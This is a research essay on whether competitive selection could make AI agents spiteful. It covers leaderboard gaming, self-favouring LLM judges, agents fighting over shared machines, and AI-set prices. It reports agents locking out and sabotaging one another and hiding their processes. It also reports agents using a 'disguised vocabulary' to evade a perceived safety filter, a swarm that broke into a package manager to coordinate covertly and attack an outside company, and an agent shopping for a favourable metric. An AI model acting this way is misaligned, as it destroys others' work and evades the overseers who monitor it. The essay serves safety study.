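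Fleisig and colleagues describe two ways to raise a favoured model's ranking without dishonest votes. One is to enter extra copies of a model that the favoured model beats unusually often. This works because real models do better against some opponents than their ratings predict. If votes followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, copies would make almost no difference. In a dataset of about 100,000 votes on 55 models, ten copies lifted one model from 19th place to 4th, although most gains were between one and seven places. The other way is to ask questions that suit the favoured model. One model rose from 33rd place to 18th when the researchers added battles in Hungarian. The number of manipulations needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of votes, so an attack that took 10,000 prompts on this dataset would take about 500,000 on Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than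 5 million votes.

All these experiments ran on copies of the data. They show that a channel exists, but not that anyone has used it. Huang and colleagues include a note in which Chatbot Arena says that, as of early 2025, it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and further tests for bots.

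These defences make an attack harder but still possible. In Min and colleagues' simulations, suspending users who cast the same vote many times in a row removed about 80% of the gain from one simple attack. But when they discarded votes that contradicted the existing ratings, attackers who manipulated every vote still gained more than six places. Fleisig and colleagues tried to counter added copies by giving extra weight to wins by highly placed models. The largest possible gain fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81. Fleisig and colleagues knew of no leaderboard that guarded against added copies or skewed prompts.

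Even a proven case of vote rigging by a developer would not be good evidence of selected spite. The favoured model loses no rating points through the votes, so this is harm done for gain. The developer would also be causing the harm, not the model. A rigged ranking could spread the model to many more customers, though the copies would be no more inclined to harm anyone than the original. But if the model itself had web access and cast the votes, selection would favour whatever in the model led it to do so.

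### Choosing which scores to publish

A developer can also influence a ranking through what it submits. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million Chatbot Arena battles and found that a few companies had tested many private versions of their models and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Every rating contains some luck, so the best of 27 ratings probably overstates how good that version is.

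To show the role of luck, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the gap was within the margin of error, which was about 20 points either way for each score. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from that error.

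Arena's better reply was that the effect is small. By its own analysis, the advantage is around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggested a much larger gain, but their paper gives it as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. Arena objected that the result depended on how much variation between versions the researchers had assumed. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product, so both sides had an interest in the outcome.

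This advantage, whatever its size, comes from inflating one's own score. It can push a rival down the ranking without worsening the rival's results. A fixed test has the same weakness if developers can run it repeatedly and report only their best score.

Removing a model from the board can change the ratings of those that remain. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that removing an influential model could reorder much of the ranking. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had quietly stopped showing voters 205 of 243 models. Arena decides which models to remove, but competitors can influence its decisions. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, says it may retire a model when several companies offer cheaper and strictly better ones. A developer can therefore help get a rival's model removed, but only by releasing a good, cheap model, which it would want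 to do anyway.

The same policy addresses some of the criticism. It allows every developer to test several private versions and includes a promise to list retired models publicly. If a model collected votes before its release, its score stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

### Models that grade their rivals

A model that grades its competitors' work can directly affect their scores. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) proposes a procedure in which every model ranks all the answers to a question, including its own. The answers are anonymous, but a judge might recognise some of them.

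Suppose ten models rank one another and the organiser averages the places. One judge puts its own answer first and moves a rival from second place to tenth. The rival's average worsens by 0.8 places, and the judge loses nothing by doing this, so c is zero. The move also lifts eight other answers by one place, improving each of their averages by 0.1, so the judge gains nothing against the average of all nine rivals. Dishonest ranking therefore helps the judge only when the rival it hurts is close to the cutoff and the others are not.

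Some evaluations also let competitors set the questions. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025), each model writes questions that all the models, including itself, must try to answer. A model can gain an advantage by writing a question that only it can answer. It could also write a question it would probably get wrong, if a rival would lose more as a result. Depending on the scoring, this would be spiteful in the payoff sense. *LivingArena* (2026) also has models question one another, but three models that do not compete do the marking.

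Researchers have mostly studied whether judges favour themselves. In a ranking, self-favouritism hurts rivals as much as marking them down. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models graded one another's conversations. After subtracting each judge's general leniency and each candidate's general quality to isolate favouritism, the researchers found that all eleven models favoured themselves, by 2.6 points on average. That could decide a close contest, but it is small compared with the 30 points between the best and worst candidates.

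Other evidence that judges favour their own model family is weaker. The three judges in *Re-Search* (2026) each scored their own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other two judges did, yet the order of the models stayed the same when the researchers left out the judge from the same family. One of the three, used alone, ranked its own family last. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports no consistent advantage for a judge's own family. Favouritism may also extend beyond the family, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges prefer models that function similarly to themselves. If so, a judge could mark down only the models that function differently from itself.

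A judge that cannot solve a problem may also fail to see that its own answer is wrong and choose it by guesswork, which can look like favouritism. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by taking questions that a judge had answered badly and replacing its answer with another model's equally bad one. They counted as self-preference only the votes the judge's own answer received beyond those for the replacement.

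They applied this check to the experiments of four earlier papers, and about half the results were no longer statistically significant. On a reading test, the measured bias of one Llama 4 model shrank from 35.3% to 6.5%. On a test of general helpfulness, the bias of a Gemma 2 model shrank less, from 43.5% to 22.9%. Guesswork seems to explain much, but not all, of what earlier researchers had called self-preference.

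*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rated the choices on a seven-point scale. Seven of the ten gave their own choices a higher average rating. This preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same rating.

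The researchers then added labels, some of them false. A set of choices scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher, depending on the criterion, when labelled "your own selection" than when labelled "another language model". The first label raised scores compared with unlabelled ratings, and the second lowered them.

The lower marks that judges gave to sets labeled "another language model" are the closest these experiments come to showing a model harming a rival. But each judge rated one set at a time and had nothing to gain from a low mark, and the label did not describe the other model as a competitor. The judges may have learned from human writing to rate machines' work lower. An experiment would have to vary what the judge stands to gain to show strategic grading.

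The closest experiment to this found the opposite of sabotage. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three judges to decide whether answers were safe. They sometimes added a sentence telling the judges that low scores would get the model that wrote the answers retrained or permanently shut down, or that high scores would get it released to millions of users. A judge that regarded other models as rivals should have become harsher, especially when a high score would help the other model spread.

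All three judges became more lenient towards subtly harmful answers. The largest change was in a version of DeepSeek-R1, which marked 33.1% of these answers unsafe without the extra sentence and 23.3% when the sentence said that high scores would lead to deployment. The judges were no stricter in 58 of the 72 comparisons, though in some of these their verdicts did not change.

Nobody told these judges that they were competing with the models they graded, so the experiment does not show how they would treat a real rival. It does suggest that an investigator could miss strategic grading by relying on a judge's stated reasoning. Gupta and colleagues searched the DeepSeek judge's written reasoning for references to the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgments, even though the consequences had changed its verdicts.

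### Spite without a channel

The main objection to the thesis is that a model could be spiteful before it is ever scored. Macé and colleagues describe four routes to spite, and two of them, imitation of people and faulty generalisation, require no channel between AI systems.

The other two, deterrence and rank, do require one. For example, a trainer who uses many games in which one player's gain is the other's loss may favour a model that simply wants its opponents to fail.

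Imitation works differently because the trainer rewards a model for resembling people. If the people in the training data take revenge even when it gains them nothing, a model that copies them accurately will do the same. It could learn this from stories, arguments or records of negotiations without interacting with another AI system.

In their notes on human behaviour, Macé and colleagues judge that a general desire to do others great harm is rare in people, while the wish to punish wrongdoing is found everywhere. People playing economic games will punish a partner they know they will never meet again. Negotiators often assume that whatever is good for the other side must be bad for them. Imitating people therefore seems more likely to make a model vengeful or suspicious than hostile to everybody.

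Faulty generalisation could make a model's punishments far harsher than deterrence requires. Suppose several agents learn to cooperate because each threatens to punish any betrayal forever. If the threat works, no agent betrays another, so no agent carries out the punishment and training cannot correct its severity. An agent may then punish someone far too harshly after release. Habits can also generalise too far in models that could not harm each other during training. For example, a model might learn from fiction that people despise their enemies, and then treat a competing shop's model as an enemy.

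The objection would refute a broader thesis, that spite can arise only where AI systems can affect one another, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim about selection. A model rewarded for imitating a vengeful person would score just as well if the victim were fictional or lost nothing, so the reward doesn't depend on the victim's loss.

The narrower claim can still be tested, although leaving half the routes out of "selection" might look like a way to avoid the objection by redefining the term. Suppose a developer trains two copies of one model to outscore their competitors, but only the first copy can affect the competitors' results. Both copies start with whatever spite they acquired from human writing. If selection works as the condition implies, attacks that also hurt the attacker should become more common only in the first copy. If attempts at such attacks increased just as much in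 the second, the channel could not explain the increase.

Closing the channels between AI systems removes one selection pressure towards spite but, as the objection implies, does not show that a model lacks spite. A fixed test penalises spite only when spite lowers the score. A model whose hostility never comes up during an arithmetic test is as likely to survive as any other model with the same score. The developer might then put it in charge of a shop, where it could hurt a competitor for the first time.

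## Shared computers, files and usage limits

Developers often run many agents on one computer, or through one account with an outside service. The agents may have unrelated tasks and separate scores, but they still share disk space, memory or a limit on requests.

### How agents on one machine affect each other

The simplest channel is a shared quota. Companies that sell access to models and data usually set a *rate limit*, a cap on how many requests an account can make in a given time. If ten agents share an account that allows 100 requests a minute and one makes 60, the other nine have 40 between them, even if the first agent doesn't know they exist.

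Agents can also affect each other through shared files. If two agents save their work under the same name in the same folder, the later save overwrites the earlier one. Copies of a model are especially prone to this because they tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents started building a game together at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work in a shared code store, with the same name.

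In a longer version of that test, groups of up to 80 agents worked on a fantasy game for 12 hours. In the largest groups, agents running the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. These agents wasted a lot of each other's work, though they showed no sign of intending to. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but only because they rarely edited each other's files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents worked on the same files and still merged most of their changes.

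An agent can also stop another agent's *process*, or running program, and destroy any unsaved data. Or it can change *permissions*, the settings that determine which accounts may read, alter or run something. Removing another agent's permissions usually does more lasting damage than stopping its process, because an agent can restart a program but may be unable to restore its own access.

How much an agent can affect its competitors through these channels depends on how the developer set up the machine. Agents that all have administrator rights can do almost anything to one another. Agents that run under separate accounts without those rights generally can't stop each other's processes, though they may still share a rate limit.

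### Congestion and targeted interference

Congestion is harm that an agent causes by using a shared resource heavily. Suppose a machine accepts 100 jobs an hour and divides them among four agents in proportion to the number of requests each makes. If all four make the same number, each gets 25 jobs. An agent that doubles its requests gets 40, and the others get 20 each. If all four double their requests, each gets 25 again, and the extra requests are wasted.

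The agent that doubled its requests gained 15 jobs, so c is −15 in the terms used earlier. It would have doubled them even if nobody was comparing it with the other agents, and their losses are a by-product.

In one experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents quickly set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic gives no figure for a run with agents that made fewer requests, so the number of jobs lost because of the excess requests is unknown. It attributes the result to the agents' similarity, because many copies facing the same shortage all adopt the same remedy, whereas a mixed group of people would probably have tried several. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree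 on rules, but expects its success to depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

Causing congestion can be spiteful when agents are selected on relative performance. Suppose the doubled requests clog the machine so that it accepts only 50 jobs an hour. The heavy user gets 40% of them, which is 20 jobs, and the others get 10 each. The heavy user has lost 5 jobs, while each of its three competitors has lost 15. An agent that cared only about its own output would stop sending the extra requests. But if a developer keeps agents according to how far they exceed the others' average, k is ⅓, and the heavy user gains 3 × ⅓ × 15 − 5 = 10.

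Targeted interference differs from congestion because the agent singles out another agent, or that agent's work, and acts against it. Adding capacity helps to distinguish the two. A larger quota should ease congestion even if the agents behave as before. An agent that keeps stopping another agent's programs when there is enough capacity for everyone must have a reason other than scarcity, and the most common reason is probably that their tasks conflict.

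### Three copies and one backend

Anthropic created such a conflict on purpose, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Three copies of one model each had their own virtual machine, a simulated computer. A fourth machine held a *backend*, the part of an application that runs on a server, written in Python. Each copy had instructions to rewrite the backend in a different programming language from the others, and none of them knew at first that the others were there. Anthropic ran 120 of these episodes for each model and watched each episode for four hours.

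Copies of every model soon concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and began sabotaging each other while protecting their own work. They disabled each other's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised some of their code as another agent's.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. Runs in the fourth group never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, or about 118 of 120. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, with dozens unsettled for each model. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours.

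The 98% figure is based only on how the runs ended, so it overstates how peaceful they were. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then undid the lockout before all three agreed on a truce. Anthropic notes that these more capable models often locked the other agents out before looking for a better solution, and could take forceful action faster. A developer who judged the models only by the final state of the machine would miss any damage they did earlier in the run.

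Truces usually began when an agent realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not attacking it out of hostility. The agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict in notes, sometimes apologised, and asked a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs they instead compared their results for the first time, holding a tournament to see which language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for a measure that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, much as a developer might choose which leaderboard scores to publish. It reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents then handed over the backend, abandoning what their own users had asked for.

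### Was it spite?

The experiment is clear evidence that agents sharing a machine will harm each other through it. It is poor evidence of spite, mainly because the harm helped the agents that caused it. The backend could end up in only one language, so an agent could succeed only if the others failed or gave way. Locking out the others therefore raised an agent's own payoff, so the harm was done for gain, like the shop's false reviews.

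The sabotage also could not have helped the model spread, because all three agents ran the same policy, so the losers were copies of the winner. In any case, Anthropic did not retrain any agents or copy the winners, so the experiment could not show whether selection favours such behaviour.

The agents' written reasoning also fits a conflict over the task better than a wish to do harm. One Mythos Preview agent considered locking out the other two, which it called "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the backend unusable. An agent that valued the others' loss for its own sake would not have counted the harm as a reason against acting. A model's account of its reasons is weak evidence, but here the behaviour agrees with it, since agents that had reached a truce repaired the damage when they could have kept attacking.

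Retaliation is harder to rule out. The agents wrongly assumed that the others meant to obstruct them, and a model that had learned vengefulness from human writing might have struck back for its own satisfaction. Revenge and self-defence look the same in this set-up because every attack on another agent also protected the attacker's work. An experimenter could distinguish them by moving each copy's migration to a separate backend halfway through, while leaving the copies able to reach each other. Any agent that kept attacking would then be giving up time only to harm the others.

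Anthropic attributes the worst runs to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failing to consider what the other agents were trying to do. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson puts more weight on overeagerness. Anderson expects that as developers train models harder to finish their tasks, smaller and smaller mistakes in set-up will cause conflicts, even among agents meant to cooperate.

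### An accident among agents solving mathematics problems

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5 agents working on mathematics problems. A fault in the software that launched them sometimes put several agents in one directory, where they shared files, tools and rate limits. Many of these agents stopped the others and tried to avoid being stopped themselves. Some disguised their processes or launched decoys, and some left programs running in the background to shut down duplicates.

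This case is better evidence than the migration experiment of what a channel can do by itself. Two agents can both solve a mathematics problem, so their tasks did not conflict. They came into conflict only because the machine had too few resources for both of them and they could interfere with each other.

It is even weaker evidence of spite, however, because some of the agents seem not to have known that they were fighting competitors. They wrongly concluded that an automatic safety filter was scanning their reasoning and shutting them down when it found certain keywords, so they began writing in what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Some of the attacks may also have begun as cleanup, since an agent that finds a second copy of its own program running might take it for a leftover from an earlier attempt and stop it. That would not explain the decoys, which suggest that the agents were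 by then responding to an opponent of some kind.

Anthropic found the case by automatically monitoring most of its internal use and evaluations of the model. It describes such fights as very rare and reports only this one, which involved many agents, but the monitoring may have missed others. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk assessment, thezvi points out that models in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times. Anthropic noticed this only when it reviewed its records after the events at OpenAI described below.

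The August assessment, which covers events up to 15 July, raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. The assessment's eight routes to catastrophic harm include a model undermining research at other AI developers, but not agents obstructing each other on a shared machine.

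The mathematics agents' fights fit the assessment's definition of misalignment. As thezvi quotes it, a computation in a model is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. Destroying another agent's work to finish one's own would probably qualify even if the agent didn't care about the other's loss, so the mathematics agents could be misaligned without being spiteful.

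### Agents that cooperated instead

In July 2026, a month after the system card appeared, a much larger group of agents found an unintended channel and used it to help each other. They were taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which each was supposed to work alone. Anderson recounts that the agents had broken into an internal package manager, a service that supplies software to other programs, and used it as a message board by writing messages in file names. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the incident, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files.

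The agents shared ways of breaking into systems, and other agents used them. They began to call themselves a swarm, and some said they were continuing because their peers were doing it. OpenAI once cleared the message board without realising what it was, and the agents set it up again. Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to stop the others or report them. Together the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and was not their competitor, but they did not harm each other.

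An open channel therefore does not by itself lead agents to harm one another. Differences between the models do not seem to explain why OpenAI's agents cooperated and Anthropic's fought, because Mythos 5, the model in the mathematics case, also cooperated when it had the chance. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in August that Mythos 5 agents had used public code stores to coordinate across separate evaluation runs, and had used accounts that other agents had created.

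A better explanation is what the agents were sharing. An agent that uses part of a rate limit leaves less for the others, but an agent that posts a method can still use it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents with separate machines and a common forum searched for security flaws in 15 software projects. They checked each other's findings and found 266 flaws, and Anthropic reports no sabotage. One agent's failure to spot a flaw did not undermine another's work.

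Training probably matters too. OpenAI believes that its agents followed each other so readily partly because it had trained models to work as *subagents*, which take their tasks from a lead agent. Anderson adds that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents that met there may have been unusually willing to join in. OpenAI had also turned off some monitoring for these evaluations and was using models that were less likely to refuse cybersecurity requests. The incident shows that channels don't always produce harm, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary agents cooperate.

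### Training on a shared machine

None of these cases shows that selection had favoured interference, but selection could favour it if a developer trained agents on a shared machine.

In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at the same problem. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then makes the behaviour in above-average attempts more likely and the behaviour in below-average attempts less likely. If all eight attempts in a group solve the problem and earn a reward of 1, the average is also 1, so every relative reward is 0 and the model learns nothing. If one attempt stops another before it can answer, without reducing its own reward, the average falls to 0.875.

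| Attempt | Reward | Relative reward without interference | Relative reward with interference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The one that interferes | 1 | 0 | +0.125 |
| Its victim | 0 | 0 | −0.875 |
| Each of the other six | 1 | 0 | +0.125 |

The attempt that interfered gains 0.125, although it solved the problem no better than before. The six bystanders gain just as much, but over many groups training still makes attacks more common, because the attacker gets the bonus only when it attacks. Bystanders get it whatever they were doing, so on average it doesn't reinforce any of their behaviours over the others.

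If an attack lowers the attacker's own reward by c, the group's average falls by c/8, so the attacker's relative loss is 7c/8. Lowering one other attempt's reward by h gives the attacker a relative gain of h/8. The attacker therefore comes out ahead when h is more than seven times c, which is the earlier condition with k = 1/(8 − 1). Suppose h is 1. If the effort of stopping another attempt reduced the attacker's own expected reward by 0.1, the attacker would still finish 0.0375 ahead. That would be a spiteful act in the payoff sense, and training would reinforce it. If the reduction were 0.2, the attacker would finish 0.05 behind.

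Harming all the other attempts raises an attempt's relative reward more than harming only some of them. An attempt that solved the problem and made the other seven fail by using up a shared rate limit would have a relative reward of 0.875. An attempt that solved the problem when the other seven failed on their own would have the same relative reward, so the training program could not tell the two cases apart from the rewards alone.

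Attacks may also free up resources. Suppose that stopping another attempt leaves more of the rate limit for the attacker and raises its expected reward by 0.1. The attacker gains 0.1 if the training program compares each reward with a fixed standard, but 0.2125 if it uses the group average, because the victim's loss also lowers that average. Comparing attempts with each other more than doubles the incentive in this example, but training against a fixed standard would still reward some interference.

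Blocking an attack raises the would-be victim's relative reward by 0.875, seven times what the attacker stood to gain. Once attacks were common, training on a shared machine could therefore teach agents to hide and disguise their processes faster than it taught them to attack. The Mythos 5 agents in the shared directory did both, but that is not evidence that they learned it this way. Agents that can solve hard mathematics problems could have worked out such tactics on the spot.

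All eight attempts come from one model, so these attacks harm copies of the attacker. They also harm the developer, because the training program discourages whatever sound reasoning the victim was using when it was stopped. The copies solve seven problems when they could have solved eight, but this loss doesn't appear in the training signal because the program subtracts the average reward. A developer could detect it in the raw rewards, or by later testing several copies of the model on one machine. Testing each copy on its own machine would not reveal the problem.

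No published evidence shows that any developer has trained a model to interfere in this way. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Mythos 5 and found no clear case of deceptive or highly surprising behaviour that was not at least roughly aimed at the task. That makes hostility for its own sake less likely, but it doesn't rule out interference that raised an attempt's reward, which would also have been aimed at the task. The review relied on other models to summarise the transcripts, and the summaries might have left out a brief conflict over a process.

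But the necessary faults do occur during training. The same review found attempts that recovered reference solutions from old versions of the code or from leftover files, so information had crossed boundaries that Anthropic meant to keep closed. According to Anderson, at least some OpenAI models came into contact with the swarm while still in training. Giving every attempt its own machine, files and quota would reduce h to zero if the separation held.

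Relative rewards also discourage helping. If an attempt shared its method and so raised one other attempt's reward by 1, its own relative reward would fall by 0.125. If it helped all seven others this much, its relative reward would fall by 0.875. Agents trained mainly in this way, with an open channel between attempts, should have learned to keep discoveries to themselves. OpenAI's agents shared theirs, which fits the company's view that they were ready to cooperate because they had been trained as subagents.

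Anderson expects similar secrecy in a kind of training that developers may try next, in which several agents work on one project and each is rewarded for its apparent contribution. Agents might claim credit for others' work, or make their own work hard to follow so that nobody else could take it over. Such an agent would still look productive while gaining influence by withholding information. Anderson doubts that adding another model to watch for this would solve the problem, because as long as concealment raises the reward, training would favour agents that conceal things in ways the watching model misses.

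## Markets: quantities, bids and prices

Agents that sell to the same customers affect each other's earnings, even if each agent runs on its own machine and they have no other contact. When one agent's shop offers more goods or cuts its prices, the other shops earn less. A developer cannot close this channel without ending the competition for customers, which is the agents' task.

### Two firms choosing how much to sell

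In a *Cournot* market, firms choose quantities and the total determines the price. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither firm can earn more by changing only its own output.

If one firm raises its output to 6, the price falls to 2. That firm earns 12 and its rival earns 8, so the first firm has given up 4 to reduce its rival's earnings by 8. This is spiteful by the payoff definition, and selection favours it when k is greater than ½.

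Smaller increases in output sacrifice much less profit relative to the harm they do. A firm that makes *e* units more than 4 gives up e² and takes 4e from its rival, so an extra tenth of a unit costs the firm 0.01 and the rival 0.4. Because the first bit of harm costs almost nothing, any positive k makes some overproduction worthwhile. Jamming a card terminal, by contrast, costs a fixed sum that a small k may not justify.

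If each firm maximises its own profit minus k times the other's, each makes 12/(3 − k) units:

| k | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −1 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| ½ | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A negative k means that a firm values its rival's profit. At −1 the two firms behave like a *cartel*, a group of competitors that restrict supply to share a monopolist's profit. At 1 each firm cares only about the difference between its profit and its rival's. Its best output is then 6 whatever the other produces, so the price falls to zero and neither firm earns more than the other.

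*Are Profit-Maximisers the Best Survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) shows that when firms are few enough to influence the price, a firm that maximises its profit can earn less than one that gives up some profit but reduces its rivals' profits by more. *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) models identical firms that copy whichever of them earned the most and occasionally experiment. All the firms receive the same price, so when it is above cost, the largest producer earns the most and the others copy it. When the price is below cost, the smallest producer loses the least, so the others copy that one instead. In the long run, the firms spend nearly all their time at the output where price equals cost, which is 6 units each in the example.

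Adding firms to the market does not weaken this result, because extra output harms every rival at once. But the rivals have less profit to lose, because ten ordinary profit-seeking firms would already have brought the price down to about 1.09.

Comparing firms with one another raises their output less when they are spread over separate markets, as Ireland's analysis implies. If each market has two firms and the owner compares every firm with the average of all the others, each firm makes 4.5 units when there are two markets and about 4.15 when there are five. The second figure is close to the 4 units a firm would make if it sought only its own profit.

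Which model the owner keeps can also depend on how the owner compares them. Suppose model A always makes 6 units per shop and model B always makes 4. If they run competing shops on the same street, A earns 12 and B earns 8. If each model instead runs both shops on its own street, A's shops earn nothing and B's earn 16 each. In this second comparison, a model that formed a cartel with its own copies would beat both, earning 18 per shop.

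### Bidding up a rival's price

In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder that cares only about its own profit can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to it. Suppose the item is worth 100 to one agent and 80 to another. If both bid these values, the first pays 80 and has a surplus of 20. If the second agent bids 95 instead, it still loses, but the winner pays 95 and has a surplus of 5. The second agent has reduced its rival's surplus by 15 at no cost to itself, and the seller receives the extra 15.

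The risk of overbidding is that the agent may have misjudged its rival's value. If the item is worth only 90 to the rival, the agent's bid of 95 wins, and it loses 10 by paying 90 for something worth 80 to it. The rival also loses the surplus of 10 that it would have had under honest bidding, so the gap between the two is the same as if both had bid honestly. Overbidding is therefore safe for an agent that selection compares only with this rival, but an agent judged on its own profit risks a loss with nothing to gain.

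If the rival's value is equally likely to be 100 or 90, a bid of 95 costs the bidder 5 on average and the rival 12.5. Selection favours this bid when k is above 0.4. That would be true with three agents, each compared with the average of the others (k = ½), but not with four (k = ⅓).

In *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham (2007) worked out how bidders behave against one another when they care about both their own profit and their competitors' losses. Suppose there are two bidders, each gives the other's loss as much weight as its own profit (k = 1), and every value between 0 and 100 is equally likely. In a second-price auction, each bids its own value plus a third of the difference between that value and 100, so a bidder with a value of 80 bids about 87. In a *first-price auction*, where the winner pays its own bid, each bids two thirds of its value instead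 of the half that a profit-seeker would bid.

The seller gains from spite. Profit-seeking bidders would pay 33 on average under either rule, but the spiteful bidders pay 44 in a first-price auction and 56 in a second-price one. Brandt and colleagues found that second-price auctions raise more revenue than first-price auctions whenever bidders are at all spiteful but still care somewhat about their own profit. The auction's rules affect how much harm bidders can do, since a losing bid sets the winner's payment only in a second-price auction.

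### Prices set by language models

Selection on relative profit should push prices below the level that ordinary profit-seeking produces, but most researchers who have let language models set prices or output have found prices above that level.

Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a *Bertrand* market, where firms choose prices and customers decide where to buy. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. If customers buy the cheapest of several identical goods, firms with equal costs should undercut each other until the price reaches cost. When the agents could communicate privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One argued in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When they could not communicate directly, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings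 board.

Anthropic reports neither the number of runs nor the size of the markups, so the experiment shows that agents can collude but not how often they do. Anthropic attributes the collusion to the agents' similarity, but similarity can also lead agents to betray each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, Anthropic's agents could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which reduced everyone's rewards.

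The way a company connects a model to a market can affect whether prices stay above cost. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a market where the cheapest seller takes every customer. Some agents set a new price each period after reading the full record, including rivals' prices, and could keep prices above cost when they played each other. Other agents read summaries of their own profits and updated a set of probabilities over possible prices every 25 periods. Their prices drifted down towards cost.

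Mixed markets produced a third pattern. An agent of the first kind held its price high, and an opponent that could not see this price learned to charge slightly less and take the customers. The first agent sometimes temporarily cut its price to make some sales. Both prices could remain above cost throughout.

Bichler and colleagues also tested learning algorithms that contain no language model. Most pairs ended with prices near cost, although some needed millions of periods. But when two copies of an algorithm called UCB, which favours the options it has tried least, played each other, the price stayed 93% of the way from cost to the maximum allowed. UCB learns only from its own profits, so high prices can arise without either seller reasoning about its rival. Language models that updated every 25 periods earned more than the slower algorithms by undercutting them while those algorithms were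 still learning. This hurt the slower algorithms, but it was not costly harm, because the language models gained the sales.

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) let language models choose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. The models saw their own past choices, total output, prices and profits, but did not know the formula behind the market. When they played each other, they produced less than the equilibrium amount. The resulting prices were up to 200% above the competitive level (triple) according to the abstract, but up to 200% of that level (double) according to the main text.

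Deshpande and Jacobson argue against the explanation that models produce too little because they fail to find the most profitable output. The same models chose well against opponents that always played the equilibrium or always made the most profitable reply, and their investment choices were close to optimal. In markets with several firms of different sizes, the larger firms held back output, while the small ones produced about the equilibrium amount or more. Making only the few largest firms play the most profitable reply brought prices back to the competitive level.

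Agents' instructions also affect outcomes. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that agents told to maximise their profit in the current round moved to the Nash equilibrium. Agents playing for total profit over many rounds, with a prompt that explained the benefits of cooperating, reached outcomes better for all of them.

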